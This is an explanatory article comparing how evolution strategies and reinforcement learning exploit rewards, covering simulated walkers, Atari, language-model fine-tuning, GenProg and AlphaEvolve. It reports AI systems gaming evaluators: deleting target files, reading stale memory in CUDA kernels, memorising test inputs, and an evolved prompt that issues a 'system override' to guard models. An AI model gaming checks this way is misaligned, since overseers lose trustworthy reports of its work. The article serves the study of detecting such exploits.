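A body that falls forward can score highly under either evolution or reinforcement learning. But the two methods search differently, so they might find different exploits of the same reward. Researchers have compared them on simulated walkers, Atari games and, since 2025, language models, but few of these comparisons counted exploits.

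### What each method learns from a test

With a reward at every step, reinforcement learning can credit the actions that came shortly before a gain. Evolution usually gets only the total reward from each evaluation, so it can't distinguish a controller that walked well and then fell from one that shuffled throughout and scored the same. The total normally counts late rewards in full, whereas reinforcement learning commonly discounts them. In principle, this makes it easier for evolution to favour an exploit that lowers the reward at first but raises it later.

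Reinforcement learning usually improves one policy and explores by choosing some actions at random, while a genetic algorithm keeps a varied population. Evolution strategies fall between the two. They keep one list of network parameters, test a new population of randomly perturbed copies in each iteration, and use the scores to adjust the original list.

In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used evolution strategies to train simulated humanoids to walk. Some walked sideways or backwards. These gaits still covered ground, but the researchers never observed them with TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Mania and colleagues later saw backwards walking with their simplified evolution strategy too, so it was probably not a fluke. The search method can therefore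 affect which behaviour emerges under a given reward.

### The average over perturbations

Let θ be the network's parameters and F(θ) its score. An evolution strategy tries to maximise

J(θ) = the average of F(θ + σε),

where ε contains one random number per parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the perturbations. In each iteration, the program draws n perturbations, measures their scores F₁ to Fₙ, and changes θ to

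θ + α(F₁ε₁ + … + Fₙεₙ) / (nσ),

where α sets the size of the update. Perturbations that score above average therefore tend to pull θ in their direction.

Suppose an exploit scores 100 points but works under only 1% of perturbations to the parameters, scoring nothing under the rest, so its average is 1. An intended solution that scores 10 points under every perturbation averages 10, so the evolution strategy favours it. A method that scored only the unperturbed parameters would favour the exploit.

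The result depends on σ. In the table, the exploit works only while one particular parameter stays within 0.01 of its ideal value.

| σ | Perturbations the exploit survives | Exploit's average score | Honest solution's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| 0.08 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 68% | 68 | 10 |

An exploit is also less likely to survive perturbation when it depends on more parameters. If twelve parameters must all stay within one standard deviation of their ideal values, the exploit survives only about 1% of perturbations, because each parameter has a 68% chance of staying in range and 0.68^12 is about 0.01.

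Averaging over perturbations does not protect against an exploit that survives most of them. A tall, rigid body falls over under almost any controller. If falling earns 12 points and still happens under 95% of perturbations, it averages 11.4 points and beats the intended solution. Standing still to collect a survival bonus, as some of Mania and colleagues' policies did, is probably also robust to most perturbations.

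Solutions that behave as intended can be fragile too. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested evolution strategies on two-parameter landscapes. In one, the score rose along a path that steadily narrowed. With large perturbations, the search stopped partway because too many of the perturbed copies fell off the path. In another, high scores surrounded a small hole where the score was zero. The search settled over the hole because most perturbed copies landed in the high-scoring area around it. A designer who then used the unperturbed parameters would get a score of zero.

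Reinforcement learning also averages over noise, but the noise is in the actions. An exploit that needs 100 exact actions in a row succeeds about 0.003% of the time if the policy chooses each with a probability of 0.9, and about 90% of the time if the probability is 0.999. Training can make a fragile sequence reliable by raising these probabilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related known tendency, entropy collapse, in which a language model's choices become increasingly concentrated during reinforcement learning. In the evolution strategies described here, σ is fixed, so the search can't reduce its own noise to make a fragile exploit reliable.

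### Humanoids with perturbed networks

Lehman, Chen and their team also checked whether this preference for robust solutions appears in a large network. They used networks with about 167,000 weights that controlled simulated humanoids, and independently trained ten models each with an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO. All the models had reached a score of about 6,000. The researchers made 1,000 perturbed copies of each model with σ = 0.02, ran each copy 100 times, and divided the median perturbed score by the original score.

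When perturbed, the models trained by the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their score than the others. This supports the theory, but the perturbations were the same size as those used in the evolution strategy's training, so the test measured the property that training had selected for.

The genetic algorithm produced the least robust models, below those trained by TRPO. Its mutations were about nine times smaller, because larger ones destabilised it, and its selection didn't reward candidates for having robust offspring. So the resistance to fragile exploits comes from averaging over large perturbations and doesn't extend to evolutionary methods in general.

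Robustness to changed weights also doesn't guarantee robustness to a changed environment. Lehman, Chen and colleagues left open whether the first leads to the second, and an Atari experiment gave a discouraging example.

### Two exploits in Q*bert

In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, the player jumps between platforms to complete each level while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks with 1.7 million parameters to play it and seven other games, using each game's points as the fitness score. Their basic evolution strategy tested 798 perturbed networks per iteration and moved the parameters towards those of the best 50.

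One network collected some points and then, instead of completing the level, waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

Another network completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game did not advance, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly 1 million points before the episode timed out. Chrabaszcz and his colleagues didn't know why. This exploit depended on a bug in the game, while luring the enemy only exploited a reward that favoured points over progress.

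The bug was hard to trigger reliably. The researchers ran the finished network 30 times with slightly different starts, and 22 of the runs scored low. Its average score was 263,242, while the other two networks trained in the same way averaged 16,673 and 5,137. An evolution strategy can therefore find an exploit that often fails when the start of the game changes slightly.

The argument from averages also applies only loosely to this algorithm, which weights the best 50 networks by rank and ignores the rest, however badly they do. If 1% of the perturbations (eight networks) triggered an exploit, they would take the top eight places and receive about 44% of the total weight in the update.

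Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran two kinds of evolution strategy but no reinforcement learning algorithm, so their results don't show that reinforcement learning would have missed the bug. The usual training conditions also differ. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes clip Atari rewards so that a large gain counts no more than a small one, which would reduce the incentive to seek very large gains. Some also end the training episode whenever the player loses a life, which would make luring the enemy pointless. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't clip rewards, and they kept episodes going after a death specifically to allow strategies that span several lives.

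Evolution strategies also got stuck on poor solutions. In *Seaquest*, most networks dived to the seabed and shot left and right until they ran out of oxygen. This scored far more than random play, and the search rarely found anything better.

### A claim of less reward hacking in language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters. They report that it was less prone than reinforcement learning to reward hacking, which here means earning the reward through an exploit.

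The reinforcement learning method in the comparison was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a standard method for language models. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores each one, and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. Every word in a response gets the same credit, so GRPO, like evolution, learns from one total score per response. This removes one of the usual differences between the two methods.

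The hacking test used the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a reward for short answers:

R = −|length of the response − length of the shortest correct answer|.

The researchers trained the models on only two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, with the answer "8", and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the answer "No". Both methods generated 30 responses per prompt in each of 1,000 iterations, and the researchers ran each setting four times. They then tested the models on eight other simple questions, sampling 20 responses to each.

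The researchers counted a response as reward hacking if it was short but consisted of nonsensical symbols. They also measured KL divergence, which indicates how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. GRPO can include a penalty for this divergence, weighted by β, but the evolution strategy had no such penalty.

| Method | Setting | Average reward | KL divergence | Hacking observed |
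|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategy | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

The reported rewards are positive, but the formula never gives a positive value, so they were presumably rescaled. The averages also leave out the models that hacked the reward, which may be why GRPO seems to have stayed closest to the original model when it had no penalty for moving away from it.

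The result supports only the claim that, in this task, the evolution strategy avoided an exploit that GRPO sometimes found when its penalty was absent or very weak. A slightly larger penalty also prevented the exploit without reducing the reward. Qiu, Gan and their team point out that the right penalty probably varies between problems and may take a long search to find, so not needing one is an advantage.

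But the paper says only that GRPO "sometimes" hacked the reward, without giving a rate. None of the evolution strategy's twelve runs, four at each of three noise settings, produced the exploit. If each run had a 20% chance of producing it, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the twelve did.

### Why nonsense could earn full marks

The reward in this test doesn't check whether an answer is correct. For the sum 3 + 5, any single character gets the maximum reward of 0, including the correct answer, "8". Suppose GRPO samples four responses: "The answer is 8.", "3 + 5 = 8", "8" and "#". Their rewards are −15, −8, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about −1.48, −0.36, 0.92 and 0.92. Since "8" and the meaningless "#" get the same positive score, GRPO reinforces them equally.

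In the earlier example, the exploit earned ten times the reward of the intended solution. Here the two earn the same reward, so the experiment mainly tests whether a method drifts into nonsense when doing so doesn't change the reward. It can't show whether an evolution strategy would avoid an exploit that earned more than a correct answer. The definition of hacking is also narrow, because it excludes short, readable answers that are wrong.

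Qiu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference. The first is that an evolution strategy optimises a population of perturbed models together, and models similar to one that hacks the reward rarely score well themselves. The second is that GRPO adds randomness at every word, which gives it more chances to find a symbol that raises the reward. They say that their account of the mechanism still lacks direct evidence.

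Part of the protection may also come from how the models generated text during training. Their evolution strategy always took each perturbed model's most likely next word, while GRPO sampled from all the possible next words. A symbol with a probability of 1% will probably appear in a few hundred sampled responses, and GRPO will then make it more common. A perturbed model gets no reward for that symbol unless the symbol is its most likely choice. Running the evolution strategy with sampled responses would test this explanation.

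### Later comparisons and a weak baseline

Studies from 2026 have repeated the accuracy comparison but apparently not the hacking test. They also raise doubts about how well the original GRPO runs represent the method.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reused the same evolution strategy code but took GRPO from a different software library. One task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table compares their accuracies with the original ones, which include results for two GRPO group sizes.

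| Model | Method | Original accuracy | Accuracy in the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Evolution strategy | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 13.9–14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Evolution strategy | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 13.0–14.5% | 37.6% |

GRPO improved greatly for both models and came out ahead in seven of the study's eight combinations of model and task. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO software, its settings or the evaluation may explain the discrepancy. They also report the best accuracy reached during training, which is more generous than testing at a fixed point. Even so, if the choice of software and settings can quadruple GRPO's accuracy on one task, it could plausibly change how often GRPO produces nonsense on another.

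In the original hacking test, the researchers ran GRPO with eleven values of β and four learning rates, which control the size of each update. Higher learning rates brought more reward and more divergence from the original model, and the highest average rewards came from the highest rate with little or no penalty. The hacking appeared in these settings, so GRPO may have hacked the reward partly because it was making the largest changes to the model's behaviour.

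Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, removed GRPO's penalty and compared the methods on four tasks with the model Qwen3-4B. After 300 iterations, the evolution strategy was more accurate on all four, so a good GRPO baseline doesn't always outperform evolution. They then trained the model on the tasks one after another, with 100 iterations per task for the evolution strategy. On the first task, the evolution strategy again diverged slightly less than GRPO from the original model. Over the whole sequence, however, the ratio of change on the other tasks to change on the task in training was more than twice as high for the evolution strategy as for GRPO, although it varied widely between runs. Evolution strategies therefore don't always stay close to the original model.

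Most of the weight change had nothing to do with the reward. If a parameter doesn't affect the score, the evolution strategy still moves it by a small random amount in each iteration. For d such parameters, N perturbations per iteration and T iterations, these movements add up to a distance of about

α√(dT / N).

With α = 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 30 perturbations and 100 iterations, the formula gives a weight change of about 87. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28 after the first task, compared with only 1.00 for GRPO. After 400 iterations, the formula gives 173, and they measured 173.00.

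This drift can damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure, but it isn't an exploit, because it earns no reward. General knowledge, measured by the MMLU test, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% under GRPO, but instruction following improved by 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. Abdi and colleagues also found that an earlier ability kept declining under the evolution strategy after performance on the new task had levelled off.

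### A search for loopholes in regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared the two approaches on a task that measured exploit-finding. They took 32 real regulations with loopholes that lawmakers or regulators had later closed, and removed the corrections. A language model then wrote plans for acting under each regulation, and a simulator scored the outcomes. The instructions didn't ask the model to look for loopholes.

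One version used reinforcement learning to change the model's weights. Another, called EvoPrompt, kept the weights fixed and used the model to combine and mutate written plans. Both could test the same number of plans, and the researchers counted how many of the historical loopholes each method rediscovered.

| Method | Loopholes matched by its first discovery | Loopholes matched by all its discoveries | Discoveries that matched a known loophole |
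|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 44.4% | 61.3% | 90.9% |
| EvoPrompt | 43.4% | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Sampling many plans, with no evolution or training | 33.8% | 53.8% | 84.3% |

Reinforcement learning found more loopholes overall, but its lead on the first discovery was negligible. Both methods exploited the regulations when rewarded with the same score, so it is hard to argue that evolution is generally safer. The comparison is weak evidence about evolution strategies, though, because EvoPrompt searched over text and didn't average over perturbed weights. EvoPrompt rediscovered no more loopholes in total than plain sampling, so much of its success probably came from what the language model could already write.

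## Evolved programs that pass the tests without solving the problem

When the candidates are computer programs, the fitness function is often a test suite, a set of inputs with a check on each output. GenProg, a program repair system, takes a faulty program and a test suite and breeds altered copies of the program, giving more offspring to copies that pass more tests. The changes are random and mostly delete, copy or swap existing statements. Lehman and colleagues say GenProg is often successful, but they also describe three exploits.

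Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked that the output was in order, but not that it contained the same numbers as the input. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. Checking the length as well would exclude the empty list, but a program given 3, 1, 2 could still pass by returning 1, 1, 1. A complete test also has to compare how often each number occurs in the input and output.

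In other experiments, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a target output in a text file. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores although they were still broken. One program had deleted the target files, and the test function gave full marks when there was no target to compare with. The other programs then got perfect scores too, so selection could no longer favour the better ones. The tests didn't require programs to leave the test files alone, and they didn't count a missing file as a failure.

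Another project limited processor time to stop runaway computation, but it didn't limit elapsed time. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used almost no processor time because they computed nothing. Lehman and colleagues don't say how a program that never finished could score well. Perhaps exceeding the processor limit was penalised more heavily than failing the tests.

In all these cases, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour.

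### Language models that write the mutations

Most random changes to a program are useless or harmful. Newer systems therefore use a large language model to write the changes, while an evaluator still determines which programs survive. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve puts some of its better programs into a prompt, together with the user's advice. The language model writes a new version, the evaluator runs and scores it, and high-scoring versions become parents. FunSearch, an earlier system, evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from the model. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples.

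For mathematical problems, the evolved program is usually a search program itself. It might have 100 seconds to look for a dense packing of circles, and its score is the quality of the best packing it finds. One slow request to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials. An exploit can come from the language model's changes to the program or from the program's own trials.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

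AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in some of the evaluators instead of finding genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because an evaluator checked a condition at a limited number of points. If a function has to stay positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at every tenth of a unit, the function can dip below zero in between and still pass.

### Points that are equidistant only within the tolerance

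One of the 67 problems, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, is whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. To show that the answer is no, AlphaEvolve had to find a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it.

Computers usually store distances with small rounding errors, so the first verifier treated distances as equal if they differed by no more than a very small tolerance. Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, reported in a blog post on 5 November 2025 that AlphaEvolve promptly placed many of the points in almost the same location, so the verifier couldn't distinguish their distances.

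Suppose the tolerance is one billionth. Place four points in a column, each s = 0.00001 above the last, and an identical column 1 unit to the right. Bending both columns outwards by a minute amount makes the eight points the corners of a convex polygon. From the bottom point on the left, the distances to the four points on the right are

√(1 + k²s²), for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The distances from one vertex of the polygon to four others range from 1 to about 1.00000000045, which is close enough for the verifier to treat them as equal. The same is true for the other seven vertices. The verifier would accept the polygon as a solution, although no vertex has four others at exactly the same distance.

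A smaller tolerance would help little, because the differences shrink with the square of the spacing. If the designer makes the tolerance a hundred times smaller, the points only need to be ten times closer together.

Exact arithmetic excludes this polygon. If the verifier stores coordinates as fractions and compares squared distances, it gets 1, 1 + s², 1 + 4s² and 1 + 9s², which are unequal for any spacing s above zero. But an exact test that only accepts or rejects gives no credit for getting closer to a solution. Fractions also can't describe every shape, such as an equilateral triangle, whose three corners can't all have fractional coordinates.

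Georgiev and colleagues used a different score. They scaled each polygon so that its greatest width was 1. For each vertex, they found the four distances that were closest in value and measured how far these were from their average. They then divided this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side.

The table applies this to the bottom-left point in the example, counting perfect equality as zero error. Lower numbers are better.

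| Spacing s | Error | Error divided by s | Error divided by s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000275 | 0.0275 | 2.75 |
| 0.001 | 0.00000275 | 0.00275 | 2.75 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000000000275 | 0.0000275 | 2.75 |

Squeezing the points together reduces the plain error, and it still helps even when the program divides the error by s. Dividing by s² removes the advantage, which is a plausible reason for using the square, though the paper doesn't give one. Its printed formula measures the error as a ratio, which equals 1 when the distances are equal, so it would penalise short sides even more.

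With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex was equidistant from three others, which mathematicians already knew to be possible. It found none in which every vertex was equidistant from four others.

### Counting only what the verifier can prove

Tao also recommends interval arithmetic, in which the computer stores guaranteed lower and upper bounds for each quantity. This works well for conditions such as "these shapes don't overlap", because the verifier can require the condition to hold for every value between the bounds. It works less well for the equidistance problem, because overlapping intervals show only that the distances may be equal.

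Another of the 67 problems asks for the largest flat shape, or "sofa", that can move round a corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a series of positions. A verifier that checked only those positions would accept a sofa that cut through the wall while moving from one to the next, much as Cheney's soft robots sank into the ground between time steps. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move.

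AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible area. In a three-dimensional version, it found a sofa with a guaranteed volume of 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs. Georgiev and colleagues estimate the true volume at 1.84, so the strict score was less than 2% too low.

Some repairs also exclude valid solutions. In a problem about points and lines, the verifier had to decide whether a point lay exactly on a line. The researchers required whole-number coordinates for the points and fractions for the lines' slopes and intercepts, so the computer could check this without rounding. Some arrangements can't meet these requirements, so the search could never find them.

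A formal proof is a stronger check than a numerical score. For one family of constructions, an AI system called Deep Think wrote a proof, and another, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proofs for similar constructions in higher dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* requires, for AI-based mathematical discovery in general, that either a computer confirm a proof of correctness or a human expert certify the result.

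### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had less success with an evaluator for graphics-card programs. On 20 February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that translated operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia graphics cards. The system then used evolution to make the kernels faster. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch.

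A reader, @main_horse, tested some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated. In its correction of 22 February 2025, Sakana AI credited this reader and explained that the system had sometimes skipped the correctness check by exploiting the way the evaluation code used memory.

The correction doesn't describe the exploit in detail, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one that fits. KernelBench is a set of tasks for testing automatically written kernels. In this exploit, the kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads a correct answer that was already in memory. It could happen as follows:

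- The evaluator runs the trusted PyTorch version and gets the correct answer.
- The computer marks the memory that holds a copy of this answer as free, but doesn't erase it.
- The candidate kernel requests memory for its output, receives the same block and writes nothing to it.
- The evaluator reads the old answer from the block, finds that it is correct and records an extremely short running time.

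Running the candidate before the trusted version would prevent this, as would filling the memory with wrong values before each test.

The size of the claimed speed-ups was also a warning, as with Krčah's jumpers. Suppose a graphics card can move 3 terabytes of data per second. To add two lists of 100 million 4-byte numbers, it must move 1.2 gigabytes, which takes at least 0.4 milliseconds. If PyTorch takes 0.5 milliseconds, no correct kernel can be more than 1.25 times faster. A hundredfold speed-up is possible only if the original version wastes a lot of time.

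Sakana AI published a stricter evaluator, robust-kbench, later that year. The accompanying paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), shows kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The fault therefore lay in KernelBench's checks as well as in the company's own evaluation code.

Other researchers who use the original archive of about 30,000 kernels now have to filter it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems. If a review found that the kernel exploited the test or merely called PyTorch, the researchers rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. They didn't rerun the kernels, so their comparison still relies on Sakana AI's timings.

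### How often optimised code exploits its tests

Recent studies have measured the problem by giving the search one set of tests and hiding another. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study, followed thousands of attempts by three language models to improve code step by step. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations, the score improved on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the figure was 46.8%. Longer searches raised the share from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

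These figures count a change that happens to suit the visible tests the same as one that skips the calculation, so they don't measure deliberate cheating. Both are still failures for someone who wants faster code.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 larger programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. Each agent, a language model that can edit and run code, received a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined features that the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would check both in one query.

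Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible pass rate and call the difference the reward hacking gap. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points where it had over 25,000. One supposed compiler consisted of 2,900 lines that looked up memorised test inputs.

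That compiler was clearly an exploit, but many other failures may have been ordinary bugs. An agent can try to build a whole database and still introduce a bug that appears only when two features interact. Weaker models had larger gaps, but this could also be because the gap partly measures lack of skill.

The search method had a less consistent effect. The study compared a branching search, which repeatedly expands the best candidate, with two methods that refine a single line of programs. The gap was largest for the agent Codex when the search kept the program with the best visible score, and for another agent, OpenCode, when the search branched. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three methods. Longer searches didn't remove the gap and often widened it in the worst cases.

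Selecting agents for a score doesn't always lead to more exploits on other tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) evolved the code around a language model, such as its instructions and tools, by selecting research agents on a numerical grade. On 38 kernel tasks that had played no part in selection, later agents in the line of descent exploited the tests less often than earlier ones. The study doesn't identify which changes caused the decline, and the effect may not be general because the study followed a single lineage.

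### Which checks catch the exploits

Hidden tests found many failures in SpecBench, but they added little in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which used shorter problems. The researchers gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily edit the test files or write the expected answers into the code. They compared hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a detector for edited test files, and checked the results against human review. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

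The studies probably differ because they looked for different faults. A judge can easily recognise a list of expected answers in a short program, but will find it much harder to see that two parts of a 25,000-line program won't work together. A test that uses both parts will show that fault. The search must not use hidden test results to choose parents, or it can start to exploit those tests too.

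Vesper, a system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), checks for exploits during evolution. After a candidate passes the evaluator, a separate agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the test. Vesper doesn't allow flagged candidates to become parents. Without this rule, a single exploit with a very high score could take over the population, as the one-push swimmers did.

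Even a good judge can miss an exploit in a long search. If it catches 95% of exploits and a run produces 100 of them, its chance of catching them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, assuming that its errors are independent. Any exploit it misses keeps its inflated score and may become the final program. A person therefore needs to inspect that program, which is far less work than reading every candidate.

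*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested asking the model to briefly criticise its own work, either at random or after a large jump in the visible score. This reduced exploits on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On ALE-Bench it did not reduce them consistently, and in some settings they became more common.

The designer can also limit which code the search may change. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that exploits were significantly more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only small, local edits. In one task, a program had to spread work evenly across the parts of a language model called experts. The evolved program achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight.

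But limits on editing help only if the software enforces them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to evolve programs that choose which stored data a language model keeps when memory is limited. The evaluator didn't check whether the number of items kept matched the limit, and two evolved programs broke the limit. The researchers added the check, corrected both programs and reran the full benchmark.

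A later candidate changed code outside the section the researchers had marked as editable. OpenEvolve didn't enforce the markers for small edits, and its standard prompt didn't mention them. The researchers discarded this candidate's score and reported an earlier program instead.

### Stating the requirement in words

GenProg had no information that a sorted list should contain the original numbers. A language model probably does, and the user can also state it in the prompt. Written advice helps with the search itself. In one AlphaEvolve problem, the researchers ran the search without a hint and then again after telling the model that a smaller construction was possible. The second run immediately found better constructions and eventually reached the stated size.

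There is less evidence that instructions in the prompt prevent exploits. In a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the goal is to cover a square grid with the fewest rectangular tiles while leaving exactly one free square in each row and column. AlphaEvolve's prompt called for a method that worked for grids of every size, but the evaluator tested only sizes that were perfect squares, such as 9, 16 and 25. One evolved program was optimal for all the perfect squares but inconsistent at other sizes. The general method is slightly different and may be harder to find, but selection also gave no advantage to a program that worked at every size.

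SpecBench provides broader evidence, because every agent had the full specification and most still had a gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models are better at inferring what the tests are meant to check. None of these studies ran the same evolutionary search with and without the missing requirement in the prompt, which would be a more direct test.

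A language model can also make exploits more purposeful. In another AlphaEvolve experiment, evolved programs had to solve a logic puzzle by questioning three guards, each played by a cheap language model. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about a particular door. The doors hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

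AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should have guaranteed $110, but they earned only $83 on average because they were too complicated for the cheap models to answer reliably. Simpler wording raised the average to $94. The language model writing the mutations then proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". The winning program announced a system override, ordered the guard to tell the truth regardless of its role, and earned the full $110.

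Random changes to the program's text would almost never produce that sentence. The language model could write it because it had information about how the guards worked, including that they were language models following instructions.

Georgiev and colleagues found a similar weakness in a game where programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program could pay to question a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The best programs phrased their questions so that the answer contained the formula. The researchers then restricted the answers to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model often answered difficult questions wrongly, so the scores remained unreliable.
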